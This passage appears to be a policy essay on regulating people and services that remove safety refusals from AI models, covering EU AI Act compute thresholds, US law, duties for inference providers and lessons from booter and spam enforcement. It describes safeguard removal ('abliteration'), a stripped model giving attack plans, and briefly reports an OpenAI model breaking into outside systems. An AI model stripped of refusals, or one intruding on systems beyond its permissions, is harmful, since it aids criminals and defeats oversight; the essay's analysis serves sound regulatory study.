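The second option covers fewer and richer companies, the original developers. They might have to test how modifications could make their models more dangerous, vet customers who want to fine-tune them, monitor the training, and use their licences to forbid certain modifications. Several large developers already do some of this. This is the strongest option against deliberate rule-breakers while the model stays on the developer's machines, because the developer can stop a training job whatever the customer intends. Most of these measures are impractical once the weights are public, so a developer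 of open-weight models mainly has to decide, before publication, what to leave out of the training data and whether to publish at all.

Strict duties could also lead developers to ban harmless modifications or watch all their customers closely. Williams and colleagues add that a company forbidden to train on certain data might set up a subsidiary to do it.

The third option relies partly on tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Lawmakers would not have to predict which modifications are dangerous, and nobody would pay for a risk that never led to harm. But the victim has to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Someone who lost money to a phishing email would need to find out which model wrote it, who had altered that model, and whether the original would have refused. Few victims could do this, and a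 seller without a known name or assets has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Voluntary guidance would not deter such a seller either, though a court might use it to decide whether a more reputable company had been careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance first. They also recommend that any regulation of original developers require them to plan for modification. Modifiers should face their own duties only if harm continues. Those duties would apply to anyone who altered a model that the law already regulates and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think they had created an unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it. The law could exempt a model whose developer had shown it to be safe enough even without safeguards.

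This test suits deliberate intermediaries well. A firm that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while training it on hospital notes would usually fall outside it, but Abliteration.ai could hardly deny knowing what it had removed. The researchers wanted to wait because they had found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models. That reason is now much weaker for image models because of the trade in fake nudes, and lawmakers in Britain and the EU have already banned tools designed to make such images. The evidence of harm from modified text models is still mostly anecdotal.

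### When a modifier becomes a provider under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules bind only the "provider", meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible after somebody else modifies the model.

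Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) try to fill this gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the altered model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the large-scale danger the law associates with the most capable models. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the computing that went into training the original as an indication of such a change.

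Suppose that a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) using 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The line for modifiers is then:

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Fine-tuning this model on 10 million tokens would therefore take:

6 × 70 billion × 10 million ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

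That is roughly a millionth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train the model on about 8 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer would have used.

Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate how much computing was used to train the original model use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The lower threshold is still about 8,000 times the computing in the example. Abliteration can fall even further below it because it may involve no training.

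Modifying a large model takes more computing than making the same change to a small one, so the European Commission chose a proportional threshold, which treats both alike. It also chose to measure computing because a very long training run is likely to change what a model can do. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so most businesses can adapt models without worrying about these rules.

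Removing safeguards does not fit this reasoning, because the model already contains the dangerous information and the modifier only stops it from refusing to share it. Four months before the guidelines appeared, Williams and colleagues had used safeguard removal, which takes little computing, as an example of what a computing threshold would miss. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes another loophole, where a developer keeps the original model just below a regulatory threshold and adds the remaining computing later as fine-tuning. This helps companies that want more powerful models, but is unnecessary for people who only want to strip safeguards.

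The one-third threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that removing the safeguards from a very capable model had significantly changed its systemic risk. The modifier could argue that this removal changes nothing, because the Commission does not accept existing safeguards as a reason to rule out systemic risk when it first assesses a model. The Commission might reply that the first assessment concerns what the model is capable of, whereas removing refusals changes what people can get from it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

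Becoming a provider would also change little for most people who strip safeguards from models. They would have to describe their modification, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data they used. If they released the model freely, they could avoid much of the paperwork. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk, so the maker of a small stripped model would not have to restore its refusals.

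The table applies the guidelines to some of the parties in this trade.

| Party | Provider of a general-purpose model? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, which publishes GLM-5.3 | Yes, if it supplies the model in the EU | It developed the model |
| Hobbyist who publishes a stripped version | Almost certainly not | The change uses too little computing, and a hobby may not count as commercial activity |
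| Hugging Face, as host of that version | No | The Commission looks to the person who developed and uploaded a model |
| Abliteration.ai | Probably not | Its modification is probably far below the line, though the Commission could apply the broader test |
| Kriminal | Probably not | It passes requests to other companies' models without altering them |

### Other European rules that might apply

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe an organisation that trains a model with systemic risk on hate speech. If the organisation does not count as a provider, it has no duty to test the result or reduce its dangers. Neither does the original developer, because it did not do the training. Hacker and Holweg would keep the computing threshold above which a modifier becomes a provider, but add a short assessment of likely consequences. Anyone whose assessment showed a major new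 risk would also become a provider, however little computing they had used.

This would cover the deliberate removal of safeguards, whose consequences are easy to foresee. But it depends on modifiers assessing themselves honestly, or on a regulator noticing when they don't. Hacker and Holweg also argue that a company should count as a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's model, even without changing it. By their account, though, a company could avoid being counted by inventing an unrelated product name, as sellers of criminal chatbots already do.

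A study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre discusses comparing a model's behaviour before and after modification. This could work well if the tests included dangerous requests. A model whose safeguards have been carefully removed may answer ordinary questions almost exactly as the original does, so a general test of ability could miss the change.

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) reports that during the consultation, people raised the problem of modifications that use little compute but are risky, and that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, acknowledged it. The final guidelines still kept the one-third threshold. In later answers, the Commission repeats the threshold and says its approach may change, but does not discuss removed safeguards.

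The original developer may also have some responsibility. The guidelines make modifiers responsible for large modifications partly because the original developer could not have foreseen their effect on systemic risk. But developers can foresee that people will remove a model's refusals, since this happens within hours of release. By the same reasoning, the developer of a model with systemic risk should consider the removal of refusals in its own risk assessment, although the guidelines do not say so directly.

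The EU's new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent takes missing safeguards into account. But according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it covers images, video and audio, so a chatbot that helps with phishing falls outside it.

Finally, victims may be able to sue under the EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Hacker and Holweg argue that someone who substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under these rules. A company that charges for a model stripped of its safeguards could therefore be liable. The rules would not apply to hobbyists who give software away outside any business, and they do not cover purely financial losses, which are what most phishing victims suffer.

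### The United States in December 2026

The United States does not appear to have a federal law aimed at people who modify or host AI models. In an executive order signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump told agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release and called for classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how it treats open-weight models. Reviewing such models could be useful if testers tried to remove the safeguards. It would do little about people who remove safeguards after a model is released, because they have no reason to volunteer for a review.

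The government can act more forcefully against a closed model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Anthropic could comply because it controlled access to them. An equivalent order to the developer of an open-weight model would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

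In April, a research centre supported by the Department of Homeland Security demonstrated models stripped of their safeguards at a closed meeting with the House Homeland Security Committee. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting, describes one of the tests, in which researchers asked an ordinary model and a stripped one to plan an attack on celebrations of the 250th anniversary of the United States. The ordinary model refused, while the stripped one gave detailed instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said that a model took less than three seconds to suggest how someone might kidnap a member of Congress. Neither the speed nor the detail of these responses means that the plans would work.

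The bills that followed had other causes or wider aims. In July, after an OpenAI model broke into outside systems, a House bill was proposed that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither proposal seems to have become law.

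A power to block releases works best when developers tell the government about them in advance. The duty of care could matter more for intermediaries, but only if the final text covered companies that run models they did not train. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so a narrow federal duty could leave intermediaries with fewer obligations than before.

State law does not currently fill the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It counts later fine-tuning towards the total, but a person who uses 4 × 10¹⁸ operations to fine-tune somebody else's model falls far below the threshold. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from copies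 that other people had cheaply fine-tuned. This was close to Williams and colleagues' second option. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

Developers can also set rules through their licences. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3 forbids deliberately removing the model's safety measures. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open-weight models use, lets anyone modify the files without such a condition. The European Commission accepts that a licence can restrict seriously dangerous uses and still count as open source, so developers who add such a restriction would not necessarily lose their EU exemptions. But a licence works only if the developer finds whoever broke it and thinks a lawsuit is worth the cost. Many of the uncensored services that Lin and colleagues examined already ignored such terms.

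### Duties for inference providers

Williams and colleagues left the question of companies that host models to later research. Tech Against Terrorism has since proposed obligations for everyone between a model's developer and its user, including hosting sites and cloud companies. It thinks inference providers are especially well placed to check customers who run models without safeguards on a large scale. It also wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before they publish a model, and to report the results.

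Inference providers such as Abliteration.ai are an attractive target for regulation because they can see requests and close accounts. A law that made them responsible for basic checks would not depend on the good intentions of whoever altered the model.

The appendix to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* describes two existing laws on which those checks could be based, though it discusses them mainly in connection with model developers. EU rules on chemicals that can be used to make bombs require sellers to verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. EU food law requires businesses to know who supplied each product and which businesses bought it from them. An inference provider could similarly have to record where a model came from, verify the identity of large customers, and ask businesses that resell access to keep records of their own users. It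 might also have to respond to reports of abuse and keep some evidence for a limited time.

The provider would first have to know that a model did not refuse dangerous requests. A test of 100 such requests, each using 2,000 tokens including the answer, would cost about $1 at Abliteration.ai's price of about $5 per million tokens. Deciding which customers have a good reason to use the model is harder, since a provider could verify a security tester's employer and still not know what the tester will do with the answers.

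These duties would apply to Abliteration.ai and any wrapper that used its model, but not to people who run small models at home. They might also not cover an operator who installs a stripped model on an ordinary rented server, unless the law treated the operator as an inference provider too. Even then, the regulator would again have to find someone who may be hiding. If the law applied only to businesses above a certain size, operators could split theirs among several companies to stay below the threshold.

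### The case against new duties

Researchers need stripped models to study how refusals work and how to make them harder to remove. Law enforcement agencies may use them to simulate terrorist attacks, a researcher told NPR in the story on WXXI News. An exemption for universities and police would protect some of this work, but many people who test AI systems are not affiliated with an institution. The duty should therefore let a person qualify by describing a project and accepting some monitoring. Even then, a few would give up because of the effort.

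The free speech objection is stronger against a ban on publishing models than against checks on companies that run them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is uncertain whether a model's weights deserve the same protection, since they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. Checks on companies that run models would leave the weights available, but they would make some people identify themselves before asking a lawful question about sex, politics or illness, and would deter some from asking.

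Critics also suspect the motives of large AI companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative website Townhall, argues that these companies are promoting federal regulation that would limit open-source AI and put competition and innovation at risk. The companies stand to gain if rules make open-weight models more expensive to use, but how much depends on what the rules cover. Requiring inference providers to check every customer of every open-weight model would hurt small competitors, whereas a duty that applied only to heavy users of capable models without refusals would not affect most businesses that use open-weight models.

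Services might also move abroad. The AI Act's rules for models apply to foreign providers that supply the EU market, but a regulator can do little to enforce them against a company with no staff or assets in the EU. The AI Office's approach also works only if companies respond, because the office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers later, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

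However, a service that moved to a country with weak laws to avoid identity checks could lose many of the customers that Abliteration.ai now advertises to. Government contractors and security firms often cannot send confidential work to an unknown company in such a country, and criminals alone may not pay enough to keep the largest models running.

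## What police action against DDoS-for-hire and spam sellers achieved

Nobody seems to have measured how enforcement changes the overall market for AI intermediaries. Researchers have measured its effects on two older trades, DDoS-for-hire and goods advertised by spam, whose sellers also need websites, payments and a steady supply of customers. DDoS-for-hire services, or booters, are websites that let customers pay to knock other sites and home internet connections offline by flooding them with traffic. A month's use typically costs $10 to $20 and takes little technical skill.

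### Arrests, sentences and warnings

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues recorded victims through a network of decoy computers that booters tried to use in their attacks. They also collected the running totals of attacks that many booters display on their websites. Sellers could invent these totals, so the researchers tested whether they varied as real counts do. Most of the larger booters' totals did, and they also fell at about the same times as the decoys' counts.

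Using the decoys' data from June 2016 to April 2019, the researchers estimated how many attacks to expect each week, given the season and an underlying growth of about 1% a week. They then looked for periods when attacks fell well below this level and compared the dates with police actions and other events. Their model, a negative binomial regression, gives each event a coefficient *b*, which corresponds to a change in attacks of e^*b* − 1. For an FBI operation in December 2018, *b* was −0.393:

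e^−0.393 − 1 ≈ −32%

Five events coincided with significant falls.

| Event | Attacks compared with the expected number | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks |
| UK court sentences a teenager over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks |
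| US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai; other events (October 2018) | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks |

The Mirai case was followed by the largest percentage drop in attacks, but the drop lasted only two weeks in the UK and was not significant in France or Russia. Other court sentences had no visible effect, so the researchers concluded that court cases do not reliably reduce attacks. Actions that affected many sellers at once worked better than taking down a single booter. When HackForums closed its booter section after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent, customers lost the main place to find and compare sellers.

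The researchers found the falls first, then looked for events to explain them, so some matches may be coincidences. In the 13 weeks after the HackForums closure, police also arrested 34 people, mostly young booter users, in an international operation. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the FBI's December 2018 operation using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found a temporary reduction, though a smaller one, and saw one booter quickly resume business at a new address.

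The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried a gentler method from late December 2017 to June 2018, buying Google advertisements that warned people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British victims had been growing, but during the campaign the slope of their trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1, while the slope for American victims rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth in the UK resumed a few months after the advertisements ended. Collier and colleagues think the campaign mainly stopped new people from starting. The United States is a reasonable comparison because customers in both countries often use the same forums, but comparing two countries cannot rule out another cause.

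### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 DDoS-for-hire services, or booters, about half of those then operating. US authorities seized another 13 domains on May 5, 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) evaluates both operations. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank booters beforehand. After the seizures, the domains led to a warning page that the researchers hosted, so they could count the visitors still looking for each service.

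Many sellers returned almost immediately. Of the 48 booters in the first operation, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours and most under nearly the same name. All 11 booters in the second operation returned, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of them had already survived the first seizure, and their operators had become quick at getting a newly bought domain running.

Most customers did not follow the booters to their replacement sites, which received 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. About three-quarters of the internet addresses that reached the warning page had tried only one seized site, which suggests that many customers knew only one seller. Some of the 23 booters that stayed closed had clearly left the business, and former operators offered their source code for sale or looked for freelance work.

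Yet the number of attacks soon recovered. Vu and colleagues compared data from two networks of decoys, the security company Netscout and the booters' own attack totals. After the first operation, the booters' totals fell significantly, and the other three sources show a significant fall in the kind of attack most associated with booters. The fall was an estimated 20–40% and lasted about six weeks at most. In Netscout's data, for example, such attacks fell from about 100,000 a week to 70,000. None of the sources shows a significant effect from the second operation. These figures may also overstate the effect of the first, because attacks often dip around Christmas, and two of the sources show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

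The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both operations but did not absorb the closed sites' business. Smaller new booters supplied much of the recovery, so displacement did not require customers to find their old seller again.

The NCA also ran fake booters that gave people who registered a warning instead of an attack. The fake sites had 7,001 visits in the two months around the first takedown, but interest faded within about a week of its peak. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that the sites were also meant to make customers wonder whether their next seller was the police. Forum members began to warn each other about such traps, and the once common belief that booters were legal became much rarer. It is hard to tell how much the fake sites contributed to these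 changes, since arrests, seizures and advertisements carried the same message.

Police have since put more effort into reaching customers. *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that police in a 21-country operation in April 2026 sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected users, took down 53 domains and made four arrests. In September, the US Justice Department seized the booter NightmareStresser. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that the department had already seized another of its domains in 2022, so the service lasted nearly four years after that seizure.

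### How spam sellers lost their banks

A new domain costs a seller very little, so researchers studying spam looked for something harder to replace. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam. They focused on shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, then tried to buy from them.

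When someone pays by card, the money goes from the customer's bank to the seller's bank through a network such as Visa. The researchers used prepaid Visa cards from a company that agreed to share its records, which identified the seller's bank. They attempted 120 purchases, and the 76 that were authorised involved only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. This percentage assumes that shops in the same sales programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the purchases.

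Losing a bank hurt these sellers far more than losing a website. Opening a new account could take days or weeks, and banks that accepted risky businesses commonly held back 10% of each seller's revenue for three to six months. A seller whose account closed could lose all the withheld money.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), by some of the same researchers, studied what happened when companies used this weakness. The researchers made 429 successful purchases from 40 sales programmes over two years. During that time, trademark owners were making their own test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which identified the seller's bank and could fine the bank if it kept the seller as a customer. An account that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. The researchers compared what sellers did after losing an account to a complaint with what they did when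 an account went out of use without one.

| What the seller did next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Moved to another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Accepted no further purchase from the researchers | 18% | 21% |

Complaints therefore forced many sellers to change banks, but the share that stopped taking the researchers' payments was nearly the same in both groups. Complaints had much more effect on sellers of pirated software. From November 2011, one large software company complained about these sellers systematically and pursued each new account they opened. Several programmes shut down, but two kept their banks by dropping that company's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of other companies' software. A forum member wrote, incorrectly, that all the programmes had closed.

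The larger trade in medicines adapted better. Some sellers disguised their transactions as sales of groceries or cosmetics. Others demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, but this also drove away customers. One person who advertised for such a seller said only about 10% of his orders now went through. A few programmes tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards, apparently without success.

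McCoy and colleagues measured sellers' access to payments. They did not measure whether people received less spam or bought fewer of these goods overall. There is good evidence that cutting off payments can close a particular line of business when someone pursues every seller, but weaker evidence on how much it reduces the wider trade.

### What should carry over to AI services

Like booters, wrappers and proxy resellers have to keep a service running after each sale. If the police seized Kriminal's domain, its operators could probably open a new site within a day or two, but many customers who found the old one through Google might not find the new one. The booter studies suggest that such a seizure would disrupt the market for weeks rather than months. Microsoft's seizure of one website in the Storm-2139 case was closer in scale to the Webstresser takedown than to the FBI's larger operations.

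Acting against many AI sellers at once should therefore work better than closing them one by one, particularly if model providers close the sellers' accounts in the same week. A seller who opened a new website would then also need new access to a model. Suppliers that serve other sellers are especially useful targets. When the booter Webstresser closed, several smaller booters disappeared too, probably because they had been reselling its attacks. Closing a transfer station that sells model access wholesale could similarly disrupt the sellers that depend on it, though they may already have a second supplier.

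Raising the price of accounts is another option. Google (2015) says that its work against people who registered accounts in bulk made Google accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market. Like the cost of identity checks, higher prices would mainly hurt resellers who earn little from each account.

Warnings are most likely to work on customers who do not realise they are breaking the law. The NCA's first advertising campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, although similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term results. British customers of nudify sites are a promising audience, since many may not know that requesting a fake nude of someone without their consent is now a crime. It would be false to tell a novelist who uses a stripped model, or most programmers who buy from a transfer station, that they are breaking the law. But an advertisement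 could truthfully warn those programmers that the seller can read their code and may supply a different model.

Pressure on payments also suits nudify sites best. They sell cheap pictures to ordinary people, and some already disguise card payments, as the medicine sellers did. Card networks have much less influence over transfer stations that take WeChat Pay or Alipay, so Chinese payment companies would have to act. If a model developer complained about misuse of its name, it could face the same evasion as the software company did. A reseller might stop advertising "Claude" and describe the same product in other words its customers understand.

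Cryptocurrency weakens this kind of pressure, but sellers still benefit from convenient payment methods. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite, though vDOS probably remained profitable. Booters have since moved largely to cryptocurrency, and the trade survives. Kriminal started with cryptocurrency, so it has no card customers to lose. Its payment service could still refuse to deal with it, but the operators could switch to another or accept transfers directly.

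AI customers also have better substitutes than booter customers. People without technical skills may give up if they cannot find a working booter, and the long-lasting effect of the HackForums closure suggests that many did. But a customer who loses a criminal chatbot can switch to a free model, so a fall in a wrapper's sales would be weaker evidence that misuse fell than the decoys' counts were for booters.

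### Why downloaded models are different

Most of these results probably do not apply to models with their safeguards removed that people run on their own computers. A booter has to provide servers and network capacity for every attack, but a downloaded model keeps working without its publisher, who often takes no payments.

The seller of a private stripped model could respond to pressure by publishing it. Nobody seems to have reported such a case, but something similar happened in the history of booters. In September 2016, one of Mirai's authors published its source code on HackForums. Mirai is software that takes control of other people's devices and uses them in attacks. Collier and colleagues say he apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later, someone used Mirai in an attack that disrupted Twitter, Netflix and other large sites. Courts later sentenced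 its authors, but the code remained public.

The HackForums result is the most likely to apply to free models, because the forum closed a place where people found services. A Hugging Face ban on stripped models could similarly put off casual users. But anyone who kept looking would need to find a model only once, whereas booter customers had to find another working service whenever theirs closed.

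Hosted models are much more like booters. A company such as Abliteration.ai needs computers, a website and payments every day, so a court order or the loss of a supplier could interrupt its service.

### The data a study of AI services would need

Researchers can count many DDoS attacks without the sellers' help, because the attacks reach decoys and security companies. They cannot count AI-written phishing emails in the same way, since an email rarely shows which model wrote it. The best substitute for such counts would be weekly figures from model providers on harmful requests and on accounts closed for reselling. Providers would have to apply the same detection rules throughout, or recheck old records with any new rules. Otherwise an improved detector could make misuse appear to rise just after a successful takedown.

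Researchers would also need to survey the market regularly, as Vu and colleagues did when they visited 207 booters every Monday for two years. Some AI sellers already publish totals, such as Kriminal's counts of users and messages. Researchers could test those numbers the way Collier and colleagues tested the booters' counters. If police seized a site, researchers could use a warning page like the one in 2022 to measure how many customers came back and for how long.

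To detect displacement, the study would have to track the alternatives over the same weeks. Hugging Face could provide download figures for stripped models, and inference providers could report how much their customers use those models. The study would also need measures of harm, such as victims' reports of fake nude images. If sales fell but victims' reports did not change, that would suggest most customers had switched to the alternatives.

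Finally, the researchers would need a comparison group and a long enough record from before the intervention. A provider could introduce an identity check in some countries several months before others, then compare prices and account closures, as Collier and colleagues compared the UK with the United States. A comparison group is especially important for AI because the market changes so quickly. If a better or cheaper model came out in the week of a takedown, researchers without a comparison group could easily mistake the model's effect for the effect of the takedown.
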